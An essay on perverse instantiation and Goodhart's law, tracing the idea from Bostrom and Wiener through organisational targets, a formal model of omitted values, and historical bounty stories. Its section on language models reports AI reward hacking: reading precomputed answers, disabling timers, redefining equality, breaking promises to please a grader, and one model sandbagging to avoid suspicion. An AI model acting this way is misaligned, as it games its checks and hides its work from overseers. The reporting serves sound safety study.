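# Perverse instantiation: how sensible targets can defeat the aim they were set to serve

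## What perverse instantiation means, for one goal and for several

Perverse instantiation is a failure in which a machine meets its goal as stated, but in a way that defeats what the people who set it wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. His standard example is the harmless-sounding goal "make us smile". The programmers probably imagine a machine telling jokes. But a machine could instead paralyse people's facial muscles into a fixed grin, which is more reliable because jokes sometimes fail.

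Forbidding the method doesn't help much. John Danaher's 2014 commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, discusses Bostrom's example in which the programmers ask for smiles "without directly interfering with our facial muscles". The machine then stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If the programmers ask it to "make us happy" instead, it could do so with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each amendment rules out one method, and people can only rule out the methods they have thought of.

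Wolf-Brenner quotes and criticises Bostrom's definition in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*. By that definition, a machine perversely instantiates its final goal (the goal it pursues for its own sake, rather than as a step towards something else) when it satisfies the goal's criteria in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". The difficulty is in deciding what the programmers intended. Wolf-Brenner's test case is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game astonished everyone, especially its developers. They had never had that move in mind, so in one sense they did not intend it, yet nobody calls it perverse. If every unplanned method counted as perverse, most of what makes such systems worth building would count as failure.

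The objection is a good one, but we can answer it by looking at the purpose instead of the method. Move 37 surprised the developers but served their purpose, which was to win at Go within the rules, whereas the frozen grin defeats the purpose. From here on, "perverse instantiation" means a way of meeting a goal as stated that defeats what its setters intended, whether or not anyone foresaw it. This definition leaves open who is to blame. Wolf-Brenner blames the goal-setter in many cases. For example, a vegetarian who asks for a sandwich without mentioning their diet can hardly accuse the cook of betrayal for serving ham and cheese.

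Bostrom uses perverse instantiation, as in the smile example, to answer a natural objection to his larger argument, that careful programmers would simply choose a benevolent goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He adds that most final goals would give a machine reason to gather resources, and that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks a cleverer machine would be no safer, because it could understand what the programmers meant and still pursue what they wrote. He lists perverse instantiation as one of three "malignant" failures, alongside the conversion of everything within reach into equipment for some modest goal and the mistreatment of simulated minds. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains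 that these failures are malignant because they end in human extinction, so nobody gets a second try.

That argument makes two claims of very different strength. The first is that the criteria can be satisfied while the purpose is lost. Only the second, which is about scale, requires a machine so powerful that nobody can stop it.

### Wiener's warning

The pattern is much older than Bostrom's name for it. Its best-known statement for machines comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for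 winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

Wiener warned, in a sentence that writers on AI still repeat, that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". The condition about interruption is easy to overlook but important, because in Wiener's account harm requires both that people communicate their purpose incompletely and that the machine acts too fast, or too irrevocably, for them to correct it. The bottle factory is ruinous because the owner finds out late, whereas an owner who checked the warehouse every morning would have lost only a week's bottles.

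### Organisations as goal-driven machines

Wiener himself applied the point to organisations. In an earlier book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he described bureaus, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He argued that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little what the parts are made of, and that those who hand their decisions to it will get wrong answers if they ask wrong questions.

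Several later writers have made the comparison more exact. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, tested corporations against a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment and acts on it. He argued that corporations meet the definition and that a large one is a distinct agent from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, found the similarity in how such systems handle information. A bureaucracy reduces the world to entries on forms, a market to prices and a computer to bits, and all three capture some of the relevant variables and miss others. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* goes furthest, citing the novelist Charlie Stross and calling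 today's corporations paperclip maximisers, after Bostrom's imagined factory machine that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

The comparison with organisations supports the pattern of perverse instantiation, but not the claim about extinction. The inventor and computer scientist Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, argued that corporations and nation states already pursue goals that don't exactly match anyone's, including those of their founders, shareholders and customers. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist in the same discussion, answered that people on average grew healthier after industrialisation created such organisations, so their goals don't necessarily go astray. Her point still allows for many particular failures. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that corporations are superintelligent only in a restricted sense, and fall well short of the hypothetical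 systems Bostrom had in mind.

All these writers treat the organisation as a single agent, which keeps them fairly close to Bostrom. This report is mostly about several targets inside one organisation. Bostrom wrote about one final goal in one machine, so applying "perverse instantiation" to combined targets extends the term beyond his use of it. The difference is important because a single agent selects the perverse method in the smile example, whereas in an organisation nobody need select the bad outcome. It can result from several decisions, each sensible where it was made, and the leaders may even have got exactly what they asked for from each department. The core of the idea still applies, in that every stated criterion is met and the purpose is lost anyway.

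Work on AI risk has described similar ideas under other names. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes two government agencies whose contradictory objectives cancelled each other out, though both were charged with carrying out the same government's goals. It argues that when many agents each pursue their own goal, it can happen that none of them achieves it, even if the goals are similar. One reason, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), is that a higher-level goal does not settle every decision below it, so two units at the same level can fill the gap with conflicting goals.

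### The basic terms

An example from the US Passport Office illustrates most of the vocabulary. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019), the office wanted to improve its service to the public in the 1990s and ruled that nobody should stand in line for more than a set number of minutes. Its field offices reported success. Then a colleague of the IBM Center's writer went to the New York office, and staff turned him away at the entrance because he had no appointment. This was one man's visit, so it proves little about passport offices in general.

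The **overall aim** is what the people who set the goals want, whether or not they have written it down. In this case, it is good service for travellers. A **target** is a stated result that a person, department or AI system has to reach, and by which others judge its work. Here, the target is the maximum wait. Bevan and Hood's *Targets and Gaming in Health Care in England* (2006) describes a system in which somebody specifies the desired result in advance and in measurable form, somebody monitors performance against it, and some consequence follows from the measurement.

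A **proxy** is something measurable that stands in for an aim that is harder to measure. For example, minutes in line are a proxy for good service, and smiles for happiness. A richer proxy can help. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) points out that a face frozen in a smile would hardly satisfy PERMA, a psychological account of well-being whose components include relationships and meaning. It also warns that even a goal built on good psychology does not rule out a perverse instantiation.

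**Gaming** means raising a measured result without the improvement it was meant to record, knowing that this is not what was wanted. The New York office shortened its queue by keeping people out of it. This was gaming if its managers introduced appointments to make the figures look good. But if they sincerely believed that appointments would be better for travellers, they made an honest decision that worked badly for one visitor.

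**Goodhart's law**, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once somebody judges people by it. A doctor can learn something from the weight of a patient who eats as usual, but much less from a wrestler's weight on the morning of a weigh-in, when he has drunk nothing since the day before. This can happen without anyone deliberately gaming the measure. A teacher who spends the spring on old exam papers may fully believe that they help students learn, but the marks will still overstate what the class knows.

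**Suboptimisation** means that one part of an organisation does well by its own measure at the expense of the whole. In operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex operations, the word originally had a milder sense. It meant solving part of a larger problem, which every analyst has to do. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Suboptimization* gives the example of a city that improves its streetcars when its real concern is public transport as a whole. This does harm if, say, the streetcar managers make their cars fuller by cutting the half-empty late services that bring passengers to the last trains, which makes the city's transport worse. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts took too little trouble over what they were optimising and often adopted "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind".

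### Three failures and a test

With these terms it is possible to separate three failures that discussions of bad targets often run together. In **literal satisfaction of one goal**, an agent meets the goal's wording and misses its point, as with the smiles. In gaming, people know what their superiors want and produce the figure without it. In **conflict between targets**, each unit delivers the real result that its target was meant to bring about, and the results together defeat the overall aim. (Plain disobedience is a different matter again. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* has a delivery driver who steals the truck and everything in it, and he is not meeting a target of any kind.)

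Conflict between targets is the least familiar of these, so an invented case may help. A small firm that makes tables wants more profit. It tells the sales department to win more orders, and sales lets customers choose their delivery date. It tells the workshop to cut the cost of each table, and the workshop starts making each model in one long run per season. If only sales had changed, profit would have risen by £5,000 a month, because the workshop would have built each table shortly before delivery. If only the workshop had changed, profit would have risen by £4,000 a month, because customers would have taken the tables as they came off the line. With both changes, finished tables sit for months in rented storage that costs £12,000 a month, so profit falls by £3,000 a month even though the extra orders and the savings are real. The storage bill is a cross-effect, the term later sections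 use for an effect of one unit's action on results outside its own target.

Later sections test whether **the overall aim would still fail if every unit met its target honestly and as intended**. If it would, the fault lies in the combination of targets. The word "honestly" rules out gaming, and "as intended" rules out literal satisfaction. "As intended" also rules out the case of the honest teacher whose students' exam marks improve more than their learning, because the target was meant to produce learning and hasn't. The New York passport office would have served travellers better if it had cut its queues by opening more counters, so its trouble did not come from a combination of targets. The table-maker's trouble did, because it still loses money when neither department has anything to correct on its own.

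"As intended" has to mean what whoever set that one target wanted it to produce. If it meant everything the firm's owner wanted, the test could never find a fault in the combination, since no unit that damaged profit would count as having done as intended. Wolf-Brenner's problem with intention recurs here for several targets. The test also takes outside events as given, because a recession can ruin a firm whose targets fit together well.

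*Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) sets out to explain why measurement systems in British public services can do harm "even when people operate with the best of intentions", which is a reason not to blame every bad result on cheating. This doesn't show that combining goals is at fault, because a single poor proxy can also mislead well-meaning people. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) makes the bolder claim that incentives laid over a complicated set of objectives systematically increase internal conflict. Organisations with clear targets and strong rewards often suffer from such conflict and weak net gains, and the paper argues that these problems are not accidents of poor implementation.

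Real cases are rarely as clear as the table-maker's. A department under pressure from incompatible targets may start to game one of them, and an investigator who arrives later will find the false figures first. To apply the test, the investigator must then estimate what honest work would have produced, and sometimes the records are too poor for that. When the records are good enough, the result determines which remedy to use. Auditors can catch gaming, and a better proxy can fix a badly worded goal, but the table-maker could use both remedies and would still be paying for storage.

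## How a single goal is met to the letter against its setter's wishes

People who set a goal have only a few methods in mind. The programmers in Bostrom's smile example never think of paralysis, so they don't rule it out. Danaher's commentary for IEET attributes this to filters, some innate and some learned, that keep people from considering options far outside what they expect. People can give each other brief instructions because they have much the same filters, but a machine without them has only the wording to go on.

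The wording of a goal nearly always leaves something out, and carelessness is only part of the reason. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's objective with a commercial contract, which also rarely covers every circumstance. Writing down every contingency costs more than it is worth, and some terms would be useless because nobody could enforce them. AI developers have a similar difficulty with anything they can't turn into a workable score. The parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect a court to fill them later with better information, but a machine acting on a written objective has no equivalent of that court unless somebody builds one.

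An incomplete goal may work well for years, as long as nobody searches very hard for ways to meet it. Suppose there are a thousand ways to raise some score, and the setter would hate the one that raises it most. A person who tries ten at random and keeps the best has a 1% chance of finding that one, while a machine that tries all thousand will choose it every time. Good results from the weaker search therefore don't show that the same goal will work with the stronger one.

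Forbidding bad methods one at a time, as in the smile example, also does little against a strong search. If twenty bad methods score higher than any acceptable one and the setter forbids five, a machine that tries everything will use the best of the other fifteen. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its makers want to prevent regret, so they add a Regret Button and set the device to avoid any future in which the user presses it. The device then accepts a future in which a burning beam falls on the user before he can reach the button, because he never presses it. Forbidding bad methods can work when there are few enough to list, as there may be in a board game, but there are too many bad ways to "make people happy" to list them all.

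### What happens to a value that the target omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, used a mathematical model to study when leaving something out of a target does serious harm. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the human can't have unlimited amounts of everything, and each attribute has a minimum value. The human can only change the world through a robot, whose target counts some of the attributes and omits at least one. The robot then raises its score on that target as far as the world allows, and the omitted attributes have no effect on the score.

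Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute left out of the target ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the target, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

That needn't be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. It requires the set of possible states of the world that give the human at least a chosen level of utility (overall satisfaction) to be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. If this holds for every level, then under any incomplete target the robot will eventually take the human below any given level of utility, however low, provided the floor under one omitted attribute is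 low enough. This happens whatever method of optimisation the robot uses. When the condition fails, some incomplete targets do no such harm.

In an invented example, a small clinic divides ten staff hours a day between seeing patients (a hours) and cleaning instruments (b hours). The true value of a day's work is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra hour of either activity therefore adds less than the one before, and a day with almost none of one activity is terrible however much there is of the other. The clinic's target counts only hours spent with patients.

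| Hours with patients (the target) | Hours cleaning | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the clinic starts with one hour for patients, the target and the true value rise together until the hours are evenly split, and a manager who reviewed the scheme at that point would call it a success. After that the target keeps rising while the true value falls, slowly at first and then very fast. The step from 9.9 to 9.99 hours gives patients about five more minutes, but it lowers the true value more than twice as much as the step from 5 to 9 hours. Pursuing this target half-heartedly would therefore do much less damage than pursuing it thoroughly.

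The result depends heavily on the logarithms. If the true value were simply a + b, it would be 10 however the clinic divided its time, and leaving out cleaning would do no harm. If it were the sum of the two square roots, it would fall from 4.47 at the even split to 3.16 with no cleaning, a loss of 29%. A rule requiring at least one hour of cleaning would also limit the harm. The harm is unlimited only if the omitted thing competes for resources with what the target counts and nothing can make up for its near-absence. Clean instruments plausibly meet both conditions, unlike the colour of the waiting-room walls.

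Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They include only the first two in the target, since revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops, and it eventually becomes negative whichever two attributes the designers choose. The numbers are invented, so the result isn't evidence about any actual website, but it does show that choosing the two attributes more carefully wouldn't have prevented the loss if the designers never changed their choice afterward.

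The model's most demanding assumption is that the robot pursues the same target to the end. In a second version, the human can regularly change the target or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot might destroy a huge amount of something the target omits for a tiny gain, because the only safe course is then to switch it off at once. It does help if the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to gain on its target. The human can then choose as the target whatever currently matters most at the margin, get a guaranteed improvement, and choose again before the target is out of date. In the clinic, that means counting cleaning hours whenever cleaning is the scarcer activity. The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, which was Wiener's condition in 1960.

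### Four ways for a measure to fail

So far the target has accurately covered one part of the aim and left out the rest. A measure can also be a poor record of the thing it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting or acting on a measure breaks its connection with the aim.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is called regressional. Any imperfect measure equals the aim plus some error, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks large errors. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who chooses basketball players by height alone gets a team that is better than average but worse than its height suggests. This effect is often harmless, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works out when it isn't. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is weak. If very large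 errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the aim, then a higher measure among the top scores goes with a worse result, because extreme scores mostly reflect extreme errors.

In the extremal variant, the measure tracked the aim over the observed range, but optimisation pushes the world outside that range. The clinic's target fails this way, since time with patients was a fair guide up to five hours. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their limit.

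In the causal variant, someone acts on the measure in a way that doesn't advance the aim. A teacher who alters the marks, for example, doesn't change what the class knows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler case involving a reward model, a program trained to score an AI system's answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to score answers by their length, and selecting by its scores will then produce longer answers that are no better. Bostrom's frozen grin is another example, because the machine produces the smile directly without increasing happiness.

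In the adversarial variant, a second agent with its own goals exploits the measure because someone else relies on it. The familiar example is employees gaming their targets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes this variant as unlikely in its own experiments, because the models were not powerful enough to manipulate their scores strategically, and cautions that its findings might not hold for models that are.

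### Would a capable machine know what its setters meant?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that the well-known stories of perverse instantiation are incoherent because they assume a machine that is both highly intelligent and rather stupid. In the title's example, a machine told to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on an intravenous drip. To do this against humanity's resistance, it would need a superb understanding of people, yet it is also supposed to believe that benevolence might mean violently forcing something on them. Loosemore cites an earlier exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that an AI trained to recognise smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent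 to tell a smiley from a human face.

Loosemore then argues, more carefully, that a highly intelligent machine would know that it makes mistakes. It would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short. The programmers' protest that the drip is not what they meant is evidence that should make it suspect an error. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that no coherent system could hold that doctrine while knowing how fallible it is.

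He thinks people accept the stories because they picture one particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine reasons with symbols that have clear meanings, stores its goals as explicit statements and maximises a number. His alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which many simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The machine's motives would also be spread across many weak constraints, so one badly worded statement could not determine its behaviour. He adds that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of the logical kind, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people were examples of the other kind.

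Bostrom replies that a machine could understand what the programmers meant and still pursue what they wrote. In a passage quoted in Danaher's commentary for IEET, Bostrom adds that it would care about their meaning "only instrumentally". For example, it might find out what they meant so that it could pretend to pursue it until it was too powerful for them to switch off. Danaher thinks this last step has a serious drawback. If good behaviour can always be a pretence, it is hard to see what test could reassure anybody.

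*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum response to Loosemore, describes a machine that believes its programmers' protest and correctly concludes that they now regard the goal as a mistake. It carries on because nothing in its programming gives their opinion any influence over its actions. A chess program could likewise have a perfect model of its opponent, a father who would love to lose in front of his daughter's friends to make them laugh. If the program chooses its moves only by its chances of winning, it will beat him regardless of what he wants. It has made no mistake about the father, so doubting its own conclusions would not change its play.

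I think this defeats the argument about infallibility, but only for machines like the chess program, whose goal is fixed separately from what they know. If the goal consists of words that the machine has to interpret, then evidence about what the speaker meant is evidence about the goal itself, and Loosemore's machine would be right to reconsider. Bostrom therefore has to assume that the goal is defined by the written criteria instead of the setter's meaning, and that it stays the same while the machine's understanding grows. For the pretence, he also has to assume that the machine plans far ahead and expects to gain the upper hand. Loosemore has to assume that the process that interprets an instruction also controls action, and that the setter's meaning outweighs everything else that affects the machine's choices.

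The same difference explains a dispute about safeguards that Loosemore recounts. He proposes a component that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine instructed to ask the programmers first would rewire them before asking. I think each is right about a different design. A firm rule to ask before acting blocks the rewiring, but an approval score is another target that the machine could meet by rewiring the programmers.

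The seven billion people Loosemore cites as examples are less reassuring than he supposes. People do interpret instructions in context, and hardly anyone would mistake a paralysed face for a happy one. But plenty of people know what their employer wants and do something else. Loosemore's preferred kind of mind is likewise unlikely to misunderstand what people want, but it might still not do it.

### Evidence from language models

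That question can now be tested. Today's language models are closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical machine, since they are large neural networks with no written goal statement inside them. They also understand ordinary requests well. If understanding an intention were enough to make a system act on it, reward hacking (earning a high score by a route the developers did not intend) should have faded as models improved.

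METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, found increasingly sophisticated cheating in the newest models of the time. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) looks most closely at OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the function that the scorer needed to time it properly, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 redefined what "equal" meant so that any comparison between its output and the right answer came out true.

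An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, but in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR suggests that the difference is partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. Task difficulty may also have contributed.

METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks it reliably said yes, so it didn't always recognise cheating as cheating. An answer given afterwards is also weak evidence about what influenced the model while it was writing the program. METR got stronger evidence by adding instructions to the prompt for one research task and running each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs.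 When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 could probably tell, but the prompt did state the users' intention explicitly.

People doing the same tasks were paid more for better scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. (People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.)

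A more recent experiment directly tested which of two known preferences a model will follow: its grader's or its developers'. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, studied snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of o3. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The snapshots had received no safety training. The researchers had to separate the two preferences because a model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

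The researchers did this by giving the models false beliefs. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained both on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used training instead of putting the claims in the prompt because models tend to recognise such a prompt as a test. They made the grader and the leadership disagree because a model that learns only what the grader likes may reasonably guess that users like it too, and would then be following the grader in order to be helpful.

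Each copy then received a programming task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a snapshot from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. In one transcript the researchers picked out, the model recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader would only run the program's tests, made the promise and broke it.

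Højmark and colleagues got similar results with harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and even an invented European law. Their preferences changed much less during training when the documents set two of these other sources against each other, so the later snapshots had not just become more suggestible. The researchers also tried their method on two models that an outside group had trained to cheat. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for the one based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the ordinary version, and 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2.

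The study has limits. The evidence that the grader's influence grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models. Most tasks were short, and training on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways. The snapshots had no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often the released o3 would have broken a promise.

Models trained for release still show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues collect examples from system cards, the reports developers publish on testing a new model. Anthropic's card for a preview of Claude Mythos, from April 2026, describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". For Claude Opus 4.8, in May, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5% of the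 training episodes it sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected the highest rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same software setup. One method was to hide code in early submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests.

Bostrom was therefore right that a system can represent an intention accurately and act against it, and the systems that showed this were neither superintelligences nor old-fashioned logical machines. The evidence is much weaker for the rest of his account, in which one fixed final goal governs everything the machine does. A model that cheats in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and in all runs of another doesn't look like a single-minded maximiser. Højmark and colleagues treat the grader's influence on a model as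 varying with the situation, and their method can't establish whether a model seeks a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. The o3 that METR studied made little effort to hide its exploits and usually described them openly. The Mythos preview's spoiled answer is closer to the pretence Bostrom had in mind, but it concealed a single act of cheating, so we can infer little from it about any long-term plan.

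In Bostrom's example, the programmers wrote down a goal and the machine followed it to the letter. For a language model, the closest equivalent to that written goal is the grader's scoring rule during training, which the user never sees. METR points out that its test tasks probably resemble the training that teaches models to score highly more than the training that teaches them to follow instructions. That would explain how o3 could understand the instruction "do not cheat" and still cheat. Honest behaviour in front of a grader is also poor evidence of honesty elsewhere, since the late snapshot that broke its promise 87% of the time was nearly always honest once it believed that honesty scored well.

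Developers can try to train the cheating away by using a second model to detect it and penalising whatever it catches, but this also rewards cheating that the second model misses. METR cites work by OpenAI in which training against exploits sometimes led models to cheat in ways that were harder to detect. It suggests using the second model to find faults in the scoring program and repairing those instead, which is more work but doesn't train the model to hide its cheating.

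## The stories used to illustrate the pattern, and which of them happened

The evidence about language models comes from recorded experiments, but the stories people usually tell to explain perverse instantiation are mostly older and much less reliable. Of the well-known stories, only the Hanoi rats and the boat race describe well-documented events.

### Myths and thought experiments

In the fable of King Midas, a god grants Midas's wish that everything he touches turn to gold, and Midas then finds he can't eat. The story shows one goal being satisfied literally, since Midas gets exactly what he asked for. Aristotle mentions it in the *Politics*, in the fourth century BC, and Ovid tells it at length in the *Metamorphoses*.

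The story of the sorcerer's apprentice goes back to Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century AD, who has a man enchant a pestle to carry water. Goethe made the story into a poem in 1797, and Disney's *Fantasia* cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice in 1940. The apprentice knows how to start the spell but not how to stop it, and when he splits the servant with an axe, both halves carry on fetching water. AI researchers have turned this into a thought experiment about a robot that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. A person would stop after filling the cauldron, but the robot can always slightly raise its estimate of the probability that the cauldron is full by pouring in more water. It floods the building because, as in Wiener's bottle factory, nobody stops the work in time.

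Croesus of Lydia was a real king who lost his kingdom to Persia in the sixth century BC, but the famous part of his story comes from Herodotus, who wrote about a century later. The oracle at Delphi told Croesus that if he attacked the Persians he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. Rujević (2024), in *From Croesus to Computers*, groups this story with *Macbeth* among the old tales of perverse instantiation, and traces them all to the problem of defining terms, which Socrates faced. A definition can get a term's content wrong, or the range of things it applies to. Rujević thinks that training on vast amounts of data may solve the problem of range but not the problem of content. Croesus did get the range of "a great empire" wrong, but he had not given the oracle a goal to carry out, and its prediction came true. His story is therefore about misreading a forecast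 and shows none of the three failures.

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment that Bostrom published in 2003. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, compares it to Amelia Bedelia, a housekeeper in children's books who unscrews the lightbulbs when someone tells her to put the lights out. The paper attributes her mistakes to ambiguous instructions. Ambiguity explains Amelia Bedelia better than it explains the paperclips, because "make as many paperclips as possible" is clear but leaves out everything else the owners care about, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Bostrom classes the paperclip maximiser as a different malignant failure, in which a machine converts everything within reach into equipment. It still fits the wider definition of perverse instantiation used here, since the factory's owners presumably wanted people to survive.

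### Cobras and rats

In the usual version of the cobra story, the British in colonial Delhi offer a bounty for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to collect it. The government finds out and stops paying, so the breeders release their snakes and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal and says people use "cobra effect" indiscriminately, generally to argue that governments should intervene as little as possible.

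*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian conservation group Friends of Snakes Society, searches Victorian newspapers and government papers for the story's origin and reports that the bounties were real. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a British province in southern India, began paying two annas (an eighth of a rupee) for each venomous snake. People killed 74 snakes for the reward in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. That May the government halved the payment and restricted it to cobras. In September the *Morning Advertiser* attributed these changes to the expense and reported an allegation that some people bred cobras for the reward. It immediately added that the uncultivated land seemed to hold a limitless supply of wild snakes, which was a reason to doubt the allegation.

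In 1877 the Bombay government repeated the rumour as a prediction, arguing that higher rewards would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, though it cited no case of anyone doing so. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes for the money. The secretary, H. M. Phipson, thought this "highly improbable" and wrote that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. He suspected that the rumour came from people who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. He thought the government should encourage the practice. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official at the India Office in London, wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay, because venomous snakes take so long to grow.

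Fayrer's argument is weaker than it looks, since Phipson's account implies that people could claim the reward for hatchlings. Phipson was also giving an opinion about what was likely rather than reporting an inspection. But the Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, and the documents it quotes contain no mention of breeders releasing their snakes. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" in 2001, well over a century after the rumour began. Breeding cobras for the bounty would have been gaming, but hatching eggs collected from the wild was not, because those snakes would probably have hatched anyway.

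Unintended Consequences' *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)* lists the Hanoi rat bounty among the top results in a search for "cobra effect". The story closely resembles the cobra one but has a much firmer basis. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed it from French colonial archives in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). In 1902 the colonial authorities in Hanoi paid for each rat's tail. Officials later noticed live rats without tails, and found that people were raising rats for the bounty. This was gaming, since the rat-catchers could hardly have thought that the French wanted the tails for their own sake.

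### The nail factory

In the story of the Soviet nail factory, planners set a quota for the number of nails, and the factory makes huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The planners switch to a quota by weight, and the factory makes a few enormous ones. The earliest version anyone seems to have traced is a 1954 cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine, which shows a single gigantic nail hanging from cranes. A worker asks who needs it, and his boss answers that it doesn't matter, because they have fulfilled the plan.

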